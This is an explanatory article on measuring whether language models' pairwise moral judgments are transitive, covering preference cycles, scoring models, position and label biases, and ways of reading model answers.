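# Transitivity and preference cycles in the moral rankings of language models

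## What it means for moral comparisons to form a ranking

A preference cycle is a chain of comparisons that returns to its start, as when A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Transitivity rules out such cycles by requiring that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Economists and psychologists have tested people's choices for transitivity for decades, and researchers now run the same test on large language models. They repeatedly ask a model which of two acts is worse, or which of two people to save, and check whether the answers fit one ranking.

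Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, illustrate a cycle with an imagined military case. A model must choose among three targets, and a strike on any of them would kill the same ten enemy soldiers and serve the operation equally well, so only the collateral damage differs. A strike on target A forces civilian onlookers to watch the soldiers die, a strike on B destroys an ally's tank, and a strike on C destroys a religious temple. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and gives a respectable reason each time. A commander who wants the least wrongful strike then cannot identify one, because the model judges each target worse than one of the others.

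Language models' answers can form a cycle like this. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven models whose weights anyone can download dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should hit. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

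### Preference, completeness and transitivity

The formal definitions start from a single relation, "at least as wrong as". A judge, whether a person or a model, strictly prefers A to B if the judge holds that A is at least as wrong as B but does not hold that B is at least as wrong as A. "Prefers" is an awkward word here, since the preferred act is the worse one, but the literature uses it for any comparison that puts one item above another. A judge who holds each act to be at least as wrong as the other is indifferent. When Chawla and colleagues apply these terms to a language model, they mean only that its choices look as if an ordering had produced them, not that it has wishes.

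Completeness is the property that the judge can compare any two items, either by ranking one above the other or by declaring them equal. A judge who answers "I cannot compare these" for some pair does not satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would prefer the death of two particular acquaintances or of one particular friend. More thought might settle the matter for her, or the two losses might have no common measure at all. Most studies of models do not capture these distinctions because they use a forced choice, a pairwise comparison in which the model must name one of the two items.

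Transitivity also applies to ties. If A is at least as wrong as B, and B is at least as wrong as C, then A must be at least as wrong as C. People break this rule without any cycle of strict preferences when they don't notice small differences. Imagine a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later one with one more grain. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighboring cups and so rates them as equal, but can easily tell the first cup from the last.

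When a model must choose one item from each pair, every failure of transitivity is a cycle among three items. Suppose the model chooses A over B and B over C. If transitivity fails, the model does not choose A over C, so it must choose C over A. This is why testers look at triads, meaning three items and the three comparisons among them.

### Putting numbers on a ranking

A judge's comparisons over a finite set of items are complete and transitive if and only if one can give each item a number so that the higher number always belongs to the worse item. Economists call such an assignment of numbers a utility function. In *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, the economist Mark Dean proves that the numbers exist by removing one item, numbering the rest, and finding a place for the removed item.

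A quicker way to find the numbers is to score each item by how many items it is at least as wrong as, including itself. If a model judges the onlookers' ordeal worse than both the lost tank and the lost temple, and the tank worse than the temple, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. Transitivity makes this method work in general. If A is at least as wrong as B, it is also at least as wrong as everything B is at least as wrong as, so its score cannot be lower than B's. If A is strictly worse, its score is higher, because A's count includes A and B's does not.

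In the cycle, each target is at least as wrong as itself and one other, so the count gives all three a score of 2. Equal scores mean equal wrongness, but the model judged no two of the targets equally wrong. No other scoring can fit the cycle either, because the three judgments require u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), where u is a target's score, and together these make u(A) greater than itself.

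Even when numbers can represent a ranking, only their order is meaningful. In Dean's example, a snack lover's choices fit the scores 3, 2 and 1 exactly as well as 100,000, −1 and −2. The choices don't show that one snack is twice as good as another, and by the same reasoning a ranking of wrongs doesn't show that one is twice as wrong as another. Working out how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another takes more than a ranking.

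Saying that a set of answers forms a ranking is a strong claim, because the proportion of possible answer patterns that are rankings falls quickly as items are added. Three items give eight possible patterns of forced choices, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Wasson and colleagues worked with seven moral principles, which make 21 pairs and 2,097,152 possible patterns. Only 5,040 of those patterns, about a quarter of one percent, are rankings.

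### Why published moral rankings depend on the test

Many studies produce one moral ranking per model. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 3,000 dilemmas to more than 20 models and ranked 16 values, including privacy, care and truthfulness, for each model. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose the morally better of two people, each described by one act. They used about 1,700 such choices per model to rate 229 acts. Acts that concern authority had the highest average rating in eight of the ten models.

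Both groups used Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Every item starts with the same score and takes points from the items it beats. Elo produces a ranking whatever the answers are. If the model judges each pair of the three military targets many times and always gives the same answer for that pair, each target wins all its matches against one rival and loses all its matches against the other. The three scores stay close together, and which one ends up highest depends on the order of the matches. A reader of the resulting table would conclude that the model has little preference among the three strikes, even though it gave the same answer on each pair every time.

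Checks on the ranking do not necessarily catch preference cycles. Chiu and colleagues compared the rankings from a model's choices in five different settings and found fair agreement, with scores of 0.762 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.692 for GPT-4o on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the overall pattern of wins is stable, but a model whose choices formed the same cycle in every setting could also produce stable scores.

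A model can pass a test for cycles without weighing moral values against one another. Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for such weighing. They treat it as necessary because, if no ordering fits a model's answers, the model cannot have reached them by picking whichever violation is worse on a common scale. (Philosophers dispute whether a cycle of moral judgments can ever be justified.) But a program that always named the longer of two sentences as the worse act would never produce a cycle, even though it would not have weighed any values. Transitivity also does not make a ranking good, since a model that consistently ranked rudeness as worse than murder would pass too.

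Cycles also matter for any system that acts on its preferences, because they can expose it to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to it but together leave it where it began with less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a job candidate with cyclic preferences over three contracts pays a dean $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the candidate has the original contract again and has lost $60.

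All of this assumes that a model either prefers A to B or does not, but a language model's choices are probabilistic. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in its reply. Wasson and colleagues asked for a one-digit reply, "1" or "2", and read the probabilities of those two digits directly. Other researchers ask the same question many times and count the answers. Both methods give a choice probability, such as 0.6 for A over B, and saying that the model prefers A then requires a threshold.

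Whether a cycle exists can depend on the threshold for counting a choice as a preference. Suppose the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. If any probability above one half counts as a preference, these choices form a cycle. If a preference requires nine choices in ten, a cutoff that Wasson and colleagues also used, the model has no preferences among these items, so completeness fails. Stochastic versions of transitivity address this by placing conditions on the probabilities themselves.

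### Three readings of inconsistent answers

When some of a model's answers fit no ranking, there are three main explanations. The model may have a single ranking and apply it with some noise, it may hold several rankings, or the answers may result from how the question is asked.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue for a single ranking with noise. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then fitted a Thurstone model, in which each item's score varies around an average along a bell curve. The model's probability of picking x over y is the chance that x's score comes out higher on that occasion:

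P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here μ is an item's average score, σ² measures how much the score varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On this reading, cycles should appear mostly among items with similar averages and disappear as the tester repeats each question more times. Mazeika and colleagues found that the probability of a cycle in a randomly drawn triad fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% if answers were picked at random. But their outcomes were very different from one another, so many triads must have contained items with scores too far apart for a little noise to reverse an answer. Their result is therefore weaker evidence that cycles would be rare among moral wrongs of similar severity.

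Chawla and colleagues argue for several rankings. Their explanation starts from training: a model learns from text by millions of authors with incompatible values, and then from the feedback of many annotators, so it may end up as what they call a "parliament of thoughts". If each answer follows one ranking drawn from several, the totals can form a cycle even though no single ranking contains one. Voting theorists have known this since Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Suppose a model follows each of these three rankings a third of the time:

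| Ranking | Worst | Middle | Least wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Onlookers | Tank | Temple |
| 2 | Tank | Temple | Onlookers |
| 3 | Temple | Onlookers | Tank |

The model will judge the onlookers' ordeal worse than the tank, the tank worse than the temple, and the temple worse than the onlookers' ordeal, each two-thirds of the time. Repeating the questions will give more precise estimates of these probabilities but will not remove the cycle.

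When Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of rankings to the Moral Machine answers, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest estimates are less reliable, because in trials on simulated data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, had 4.86 effective rankings when asked which of two US cities has more people. Competing values cannot explain that result, since the question has a right answer, so at least some of the extra rankings probably reflect confusion.

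The evidence that the question itself shapes the ranking is the most direct, because researchers can change the question and see whether the ranking changes. Wasson and colleagues showed five models the same pairs of wrongs in both orders. They compared the results in 30 cases, each combining one model with one group of wrongs of similar severity. In 26 cases, swapping the order changed the ranking or, where the answers fit no ranking, changed which triads broke transitivity. In eight of the 30, the answers fit a ranking in one order but not the other. In one group, xAI's Grok treated physical harm as the worst of seven kinds of wrong in one order and as the second least serious in the other.

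Models' choices depend on context as well as layout. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, asking questions both on their own and inside tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. Context changed the rates at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, by a median factor of 2.47. The broad order across categories of outcome stayed the same. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's moral judgments are not stable properties of the model alone.

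If the wording of a question produces the ranking, a model can give transitive answers under every wording and still have no ranking of its own, because each wording produces a different one. A tester who uses a single wording will not notice this. To distinguish such a model from one that holds several rankings, the tester has to repeat the identical question and then vary its wording. A model that draws on several rankings will change its answers even when the question stays the same. If the wording is responsible, the answers will stay fairly steady until the wording changes.

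## Choosing the items, the question and the way answers are read

Before repeating a question or varying its wording, a tester has to decide what to compare, what to ask, and how to turn a reply into a choice probability. Each decision can create or hide cycles.

### What the items stand for

The simplest item is a single act, such as the 229 that Zhang and colleagues rated. If a model's rankings of acts form a cycle, the tester can report that as a finding about those acts without claiming anything more.

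A ranking of principles would be more useful, because it would predict choices in new cases. But researchers cannot show a model a principle directly, so Wasson and colleagues represented each of their seven principles with a one-sentence example of its violation. To compare people, Chawla and colleagues used only Moral Machine dilemmas with one character on each side, so that the number of victims could not affect the choice. The world outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used cover the widest range, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and many of them have little to do with morality.

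Validity, or whether a test measures what its name suggests, is hardest to establish when the items are principles. In five of the six groups of vignettes that Wasson and colleagues used, the example for physical care is cruelty to an animal, such as a boy setting traps to kill stray cats or a driver swerving to run over a squirrel. Models put violations of physical care among the two worst kinds of wrong in 28 of the 36 cases where their answers formed a ranking. That could show a general concern for physical well-being, or only a strong objection to hurting animals.

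A second problem is that the vignettes are only loosely matched for severity. Wasson and colleagues grouped them by how wrong human raters had found them on a five-point scale, but ratings still differ within a group. In the third group, a marathon runner who takes a shortcut to win is rated 3.4, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year is rated 2.0. In every group, the raters found the violation of physical care more severe than the violation of loyalty. A model that responded only to severity would rank physical care above loyalty even if it held no view about the two principles. Wasson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they did not check whether the models share the human ratings.

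These problems undermine the ranking of principles more than the test for cycles, because that test only checks whether the 21 choices in a group fit some order of the seven sentences. The test is still easier to pass when the items differ more in severity, because a model is then less likely to contradict itself.

Using several examples for each principle helps, but only if the tester compares the same examples throughout. If the tester writes new examples for each comparison, a model with a consistent ranking can appear to have a cycle. It might judge torture worse than shoplifting, armed robbery worse than a white lie, and perjury that jails an innocent man worse than kicking a dog. Cruelty then seems to beat theft, theft to beat dishonesty, and dishonesty to beat cruelty, but all six acts fit one ranking: torture, armed robbery, perjury, kicking a dog, shoplifting, white lie. To avoid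 this, the tester can compare every example with every other and look for cycles among the acts before drawing conclusions about principles.

Testers can also build items whose order is hard to dispute. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, started from the outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each suitable one, making a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. A model that prefers the original to some unrelated outcome should also prefer a stronger version to that outcome. If it instead prefers the unrelated outcome to the stronger version, and the stronger version to the original, its preferences form a cycle.

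The argument works only if the steps are in order, so Ajayi and colleagues checked them using another language model, GPT-5.5, as a judge. A ladder passed if the judge picked the higher step in at least 95% of direct comparisons, recovered the full order from a shuffled list, and found no strong evidence that the steps differed in something other than the intended property. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed. When the models under test were asked directly which of two steps was better, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. Unclear steps are therefore an unlikely explanation when such a model contradicts itself over an unrelated outcome.

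### How many items, and which pairs

With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triads, so the number of triads grows much faster than the number of questions.

| Items | Pairs | Triads | Triads that include any given pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 21 | 35 | 5 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 48 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 20,708,500 | 498 |

The last column matters because the triads are not independent pieces of evidence. With 50 items, one unreliable answer can affect 48 of them.

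Asking about every pair takes few queries for seven items but very many for 500. Chawla and colleagues asked a model about each of their 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both orders, which makes 9,800 prompts before any repetition. Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each prompt ten times. Asking ten times in both orders about all 124,750 pairs of 500 items would take about 2.5 million queries per model.

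Instead, they asked about only some of the pairs. Their procedure starts with randomly selected pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fits a Thurstone model to the answers. It then asks about new pairs of outcomes that have close fitted averages and have appeared in few comparisons so far, and refits the model. This predicts a language model's choices better than random selection does with the same number of queries, but it has drawbacks for anyone looking for cycles.

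A triad is usable only if the tester has asked about all three of its pairs. If the tester asks about a random tenth of the pairs, only about one triad in a thousand is complete. That still leaves about 20,000 triads for 500 items, but only about 20 for 50 items.

Missing comparisons can also hide longer cycles from a test that checks only triads. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. If the tester also asks about A and C, picking C completes a cycle among A, B and C, and picking A completes one among A, C and D. So when every pair has an answer, any longer cycle includes three items that form a cycle. If the tester asks about neither A and C nor B and D, no triad among the four items is complete and the test misses the cycle.

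The selection can also bias the count. A model is most likely to answer inconsistently on pairs with close averages, so triads built from them probably contain more cycles than a random sample would. The optional last step of the procedure lowers the count instead. It fills in unasked pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions, which tend to agree with a ranking because they come from a single scale. A tester who counts cycles should leave these predictions out.

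For a small study, it is better to ask every pair of ten items than a fraction of the pairs of fifty.

### What the question asks for

Wasson and colleagues asked which of two situations is "morally worse", Mazeika and colleagues asked which the model would prefer, and Chawla and colleagues asked whom to sacrifice. These questions can have different answers for the same pair. An asteroid strike is a far worse event than a betrayed friendship, but nobody did wrong in causing it. Someone can also think the deaths of an executive and a child are equally bad and still steer a car toward the executive. A cycle therefore counts only if all three comparisons used the same question.

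Some questions can also be read in more than one way. Mazeika and colleagues introduced their options as "observations about the state of the world" and then asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" A model could take this as asking which of two outcomes it wants its answer to bring about, or which of two pieces of news it would rather hear.

The value of a piece of news depends on what one already expected. One outcome on the list is the discovery of a new species in the Amazon rainforest. Biologists regularly find new species there, so news of another changes little, whereas an unexpected kayak is a real gain. Someone might prefer the news of the kayak but still choose the new species if only one of the two could happen.

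Items about lives are especially likely to imply facts beyond the outcomes they describe. Suppose a model must choose between ten people in Switzerland surviving a famine and ten people in Sudan surviving one. The Swiss option implies that Switzerland has a famine, which would be alarming news. A model that picks the Sudanese option may be reacting to that implication while valuing all twenty lives equally.

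A cycle test does not show which reading a model has adopted, since a model that reads the options as pieces of news can also rank them consistently. Mazeika and colleagues tried other phrasings on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and the fitted scores stayed much the same. But phrasings such as "Which option do you prefer?" are still ambiguous, because they don't say what happens to the option the model turns down. The tester can remove the ambiguity by stating who lives and who dies in each option. In A, the first group lives and the second dies, and in B the reverse.

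Items that use the word "you" need similar care. A language model has no use for a kayak, so its answer to "You receive a kayak" may describe the preferences of an imagined person.

### Reading the answer

Reading a choice probability from the first token of the reply takes the least compute, since a single query gives the probability with no sampling error. Wasson and colleagues did this with the digits "1" and "2", dividing the probability of "1" by the combined probability of both digits. On average the two digits held at least 98% of the total probability in every model, so this discarded very little.

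Many models cannot be studied with this method. Wasson and colleagues had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because its interface does not give token probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, had the same problem with Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

Repeated sampling works with nearly any model, as long as the temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is) is above zero. At a temperature of 1, a model draws each token in proportion to its probability, so if its whole reply is one digit, sampling estimates the same number as a first-token reading, but less precisely. At zero, the model nearly always gives the same reply, so repetition adds almost nothing. Ajayi and colleagues ran their 20 trials per pair at zero, so their win rates mostly reflect whether the model chose the same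 option after the order was swapped.

A small sample can show the wrong preference. If a model's true probability of picking A over B is 0.6, then 20 answers will show a majority for B about 13% of the time. With 100 answers the figure falls to about 2%. Small samples also limit how strong a measured preference can be. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a language model judged each pair of texts four times per prompt, and the researchers added half a vote to each side to avoid infinite odds. Four votes out of four then give odds of 4.5 to 0.5, or a probability of 0.9, the highest possible estimate. The four votes agreed on 73% to 79% of prompts, so most estimates were at that limit.

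The researchers chose sampling partly because chat training can leave a model's token probabilities poorly calibrated, meaning that they no longer match how often the model is right. Poor calibration is a good reason not to treat a probability of 0.7 as 70% confidence, but it matters less when the tester only wants to know how often the model will give each answer.

First tokens are a more serious problem when a model would normally write something before it answers. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, put 414 opinion questions to six chat models and compared the option with the most probable first token to the option chosen in the full reply. The two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Many replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure" or refused to answer. Showing the models a sample reply made the first-token reading worse.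 When the sample answer was "C", that reading gave "C" about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that full-text answers were more robust than first tokens to changes in the questions.

Those models are old, and the digits' 98% share suggests that preambles were not a problem for Wasson and colleagues. But how answers are read still matters for newer models. *QSTN* (2025) compared several methods on survey questions, using open models that included Llama, OLMo and Qwen. In two German election surveys, answers read from the first token were further from those of human groups than answers the model generated from the listed options, by 0.15 and 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. In two American surveys the difference was small.

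Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. Once such a model has written that A is worse, the probability of "A" as its next token is close to 1, however likely it was to conclude B instead. The choice probability is an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced, and the only practical way to estimate it is to sample complete replies. Chawla and colleagues did this for the reasoning models they tested, using only the final answer and discarding replies they could not parse.

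Turning reasoning on changes some of a model's moral verdicts. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off and on. The majority verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. These were verdicts on single scenarios, but if comparisons also changed 9% of the time, about two of the 21 pairs among seven items would reverse. Reversing even one pair can create a cycle in a ranking.

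Reasoning can also make a model look more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues measured how often a model's win rate never fell as an item moved up its ladder. With reasoning on, this rate rose from 25.3% to 58.2% for GPT-5.4 Nano and from 41.3% to 58.6% for GPT-5.4. It rose in five of the six models they tested with and without reasoning, but fell from 79.5% to 70.7% in GLM-4.5.

Testers cannot hold reasoning constant across models just by turning it on. In Madur's study, Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per question and Qwen used 2,639. Testers also cannot always turn reasoning off. Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not offer that setting. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B have no reasoning mode.

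To learn what an assistant will tell its users, a tester should sample full replies under the settings those users get. First-token reading is better suited to measuring close choices precisely in a model that answers immediately.

### A checklist for a small study

- Choose about ten specific acts of similar severity, and keep the wording of each act identical in every pair. To make claims about principles, write several acts for each.
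- Ask all 45 pairs, which gives 120 triads.
- Ask one question throughout, and state what happens to the option the model does not choose.
- Ask each pair in both orders. With 50 answers per order, the study needs 4,500 replies per model.
- Use first-token probabilities only if the model answers immediately and the two labels hold nearly all the probability. Compare them with full replies on a few pairs first.
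- Record the model version, the temperature, the reasoning setting and the number of replies you discard.

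## Removing the effects of option order, labels and wording

A model that always picks the first option can produce a cycle or a consistent ranking, depending only on how the tester orders the options within each pair. If the tester shows three acts as (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), the model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the tester shows (A, B), (A, C) and (B, C), the same model ranks A above B and B above C. If a coin flip decides which option in each pair comes first, about a quarter of the triads will be cycles, the same share as for random answers.

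Position bias also distorts the answers of a model that has real preferences, and it can make a consistent ranking look like a cycle. Suppose a model is asked which of two items is worse. Its preferences can be measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where 0 is an even chance and 2 is about 88%. The model judges A worse than B by 0.5 and B worse than C by 0.5, so it judges A worse than C by 1. Being listed first adds 2 to an item's log-odds of being chosen. If the pairs are presented as (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), the model calls A worse than B 92% of the time, B worse than C 92% of the time, and C worse than A 73% of the time, so its majority answers form a cycle.

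The same bias can hide a real cycle. If the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 0.5 in log-odds, the list layout gives A over B at 92%, B over C at 92%, and A over C at 82%, which looks like a confident ranking of A, then B, then C.

### Two ways to cancel a position bias

The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders. In the example, the model picks A over B 92% of the time when A comes first and 18% of the time when B does. Most researchers average the two percentages, which gives 55%. Averaging the log-odds instead, 2.5 and −1.5, recovers the original preference of 0.5, or 62%. Half the difference between the log-odds is the order bias, 2.

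*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for correcting language models that judge pairs of texts, proves that averaging the percentages keeps the direction of a preference but always pulls its strength toward 50%. Averaging the log-odds instead always gives the same winner, because two percentages average above 50% exactly when their log-odds add up to more than zero. Either method therefore works for counting cycles among majority preferences.

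When the strength of a preference matters, averaging log-odds over the two option orders can give a different result from averaging probabilities. If a model prefers an item by 3 in log-odds, it picks that item 95% of the time when there is no order bias. With an order bias of 2 in log-odds, it picks the item 99% of the time in one order and 73% in the other. Averaging the log-odds recovers the 95%, but averaging the probabilities gives 86%, which is below a 90% cutoff.

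Averaging also distorts the gaps between scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing one item over another equal the difference between their scores. If A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 0 and the bias is 2, the log-odds calculated from the averaged percentages are 1.05 for A over B, 1.05 for B over C, and 2.74 for A over C, instead of the 2.10 obtained by adding the first two. Cai and colleagues prove that averaged data almost never fit a single set of scores exactly, even when the underlying preferences do. The distortion is small when the bias is small.

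Averaging log-odds fails when a model picks A in 25 answers out of 25, because the log-odds are then infinite. The tester can avoid this by fitting one position bias across all pairs and a separate preference for each pair. Fitting one score per item, instead of a preference for each pair, would assume that no cycles exist, which is what the test is meant to check.

The tester can't save money by showing each pair in one order only, because position bias can then look the same as a genuine cycle. Cai and colleagues prove that their statistical model can often recover the bias from single-order data, but it does so by assuming a single scale of scores. If the pairs are shown as (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) and the first item always wins, their model would attribute all three results to position bias, although a language model with a genuine cycle would give the same answers.

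A tester cannot measure position bias once and reuse the figure. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzes experiments in which language models chose between texts. Across 27 runs, the rate of picking the first text ranged from 11% to 92%. GPT-3.5 picked the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day. The strength of the bias can also depend on the items. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of the product comparisons that used descriptions it had written itself, and in 26% of the others.

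Some order biases are too strong to correct. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B picked the first option every time, while Llama 3.3 70B favored it less and GPT-4o hardly at all. If a model always picks the first option, the log-odds of choosing one item over another are positive infinity in one order and negative infinity in the other, and the answers contain no information about the items.

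Researchers also disagree about how to record a pair whose winner depends on the order. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) keeps a preference only if the same option wins in both orders, and otherwise assigns the win at random. That works for choosing the best of several candidate answers but is a poor rule for a cycle test. If a model reliably picks A over B and B over C, but its choice between A and C depends on the order, the random assignment creates a cycle half the time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which includes moral items such as telling a lie that saves a life, counts such pairs as violations of completeness. This is safer because it doesn't invent preferences.

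### Does always answering "A" express indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues propose a third reading, in which the order effect expresses indifference. They argue that a model with no preference between two options, when it may not say so, gives the same reply, such as "A", in both orders. Averaging the two orders then gives each option 50%, which is the right figure for indifference.

In their main example, GPT-4o was asked to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. On pairs where a model had no clear favorite after averaging over both orders, GPT-4o often leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward "B". They also fitted their utility model to many language models' choices with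 and without this averaging. Averaging made the utility model markedly better at predicting choices left out of the fitting, which they call strong evidence that a language model expresses indifference when it gives the same letter in both orders.

An ordinary position bias predicts all of these results. Suppose GPT-4o slightly prefers $3,000 to the car, by 0.5 in log-odds, and has a bias of 2 toward "A". It will then answer "A" 92% of the time when the money comes first and 82% of the time when the car does. If its preference for $10,000 over the car is 5, it will choose the money at least 95% of the time in either order. The low-confidence pairs will all favor the same letter because they share the same bias. Averaging the two orders will improve the fit because it cancels most of the bias, whether or not the model is indifferent between any of the options.

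In the NeurIPS version of their paper, Mazeika and colleagues also argue that order effects do not contaminate the preferences as long as the utility model is accurate after averaging. But overall accuracy depends mostly on pairs whose options are far apart, which are easy to predict. Cycles are most likely among close pairs, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence that the preferences there are free of order effects.

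A better test would raise the amount from $1,000 to $10,000 in small steps and record the probability of choosing the money in both orders at each step. If the model has an ordinary bias, the average of the two log-odds should rise steadily and cross zero at a single amount, while the gap between the two log-odds stays constant. If the model is using "A" to mean "equal", the average should stay at zero over a range of amounts, and the gap should disappear outside that range. The tester needs token probabilities, because a small sample can't distinguish 95% from 99.9%.

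Another way to detect indifference is to offer a neutral answer, which many of the 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (2026) often chose. Forced choices therefore probably hide some indifference. Indifference is a much less plausible explanation when a small model gives the same answer to every question.

Even where answering "A" in both orders does indicate indifference, the resulting ties may not be transitive. If GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when comparing the car with $3,000, and does the same with $3,500, both sums count as equal to the car, yet it would presumably take $3,500 over $3,000, as in the coffee-cup problem. A tester counting strict cycles often doesn't need to determine whether the model is indifferent, because the corrected preference for such a pair is near 50% either way, and a pair that close should count as undecided.

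### Asking for the worse item or the better one

Polarity gives another check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A model that picks A as the worse of two acts should pick B as the better one, so its probabilities of picking A under the two wordings should add up to 1.

If a model's probabilities of naming A as the worse act and as the better act add up to more than 1, the model favors naming A whichever question it is asked, perhaps because A is more vivid or longer. Suppose it names A as the worse act 80% of the time and as the better act 60% of the time. In log-odds these are 1.39 and 0.41. Half the difference, 0.49, is the part that depends on the question, and corresponds to judging A worse 62% of the time. Half the sum, 0.90, is the bias toward naming A.

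A tester who asks "which is worse?" about some pairs and "which is better?" about others can create an artificial cycle. Suppose a model overlooks the word "better" and always names the more serious act, with A the most serious and C the least. When asked which is worse, it names A over B and B over C. When asked whether A or C is better, it names A. Its recorded answers then imply that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A.

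In *Aligning with Logic*, an early measurement of this weakness, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on non-moral judgments, such as which of two summaries was more coherent. They scored each model on whether its answer stayed the same when the options were swapped, whether it reversed when the question was reversed, and whether its preferences among sets of five items were free of cycles. When Mistral 7B compared summaries without writing out its reasoning, 95% of the five-item sets were free of cycles, compared with about 12% for random answers. But its answer stayed the same after a swap only 60% of the time and reversed with the question only 51% of the time, whereas random answers would score 50% on both.

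Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. They still show that a model can score well on transitivity while nearly failing the two simpler checks. Position bias is one possible cause, because a model that always picks the first option produces a transitive ranking when the options in each pair follow list order.

Failing the mirror test on a moral question is not always an error. "Whom should the car save?" and "Whom should the car sacrifice?" describe the same outcomes, but someone who thinks choosing a victim is worse than choosing a survivor may approach them differently. "Which act is more wrong?" and "Which act is less wrong?" are closer to true opposites, so they make a cleaner test.

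### Labels and wording

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that option labels can matter as much as option order. They reproduced Takemoto's earlier results for Llama 2 7B on Moral Machine dilemmas, then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly all of the model's apparent preferences reversed, including its preference for saving more people.

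The program that wrote the dilemmas caused this. "Case 1" was the option favoring the larger group about three times in four, and the option favoring pets, old people or males about as often. A model that habitually answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to favor larger groups and to prefer pets to humans. With the new labels, Llama 2 almost always answered "(B)" or gave an invalid reply, so its apparent preferences reversed along with its answering habit.

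Oh and Demberg rewrote the program so that each attribute appeared equally often on both sides, then tested more models. One version of OLMo picked "Case 2" in 99% of 50,000 dilemmas. They also gave four models the balanced dilemmas in 16 prompts, which combined eight layouts or phrasings with the two sets of labels. The changes were minor, such as a different separator or a question mark at the end of the instruction. The table shows how often answers differed from those to the original prompt, averaged over the variants with each set of labels.

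| Model | Changed, "Case" labels | Changed, letter labels | Same answer to all 16 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

The last column overstates the effect of changing the prompt, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.6 and some changes are sampling noise. A model that picked the same option 90% of the time under every prompt would give identical answers to all 16 prompts only about 19% of the time.

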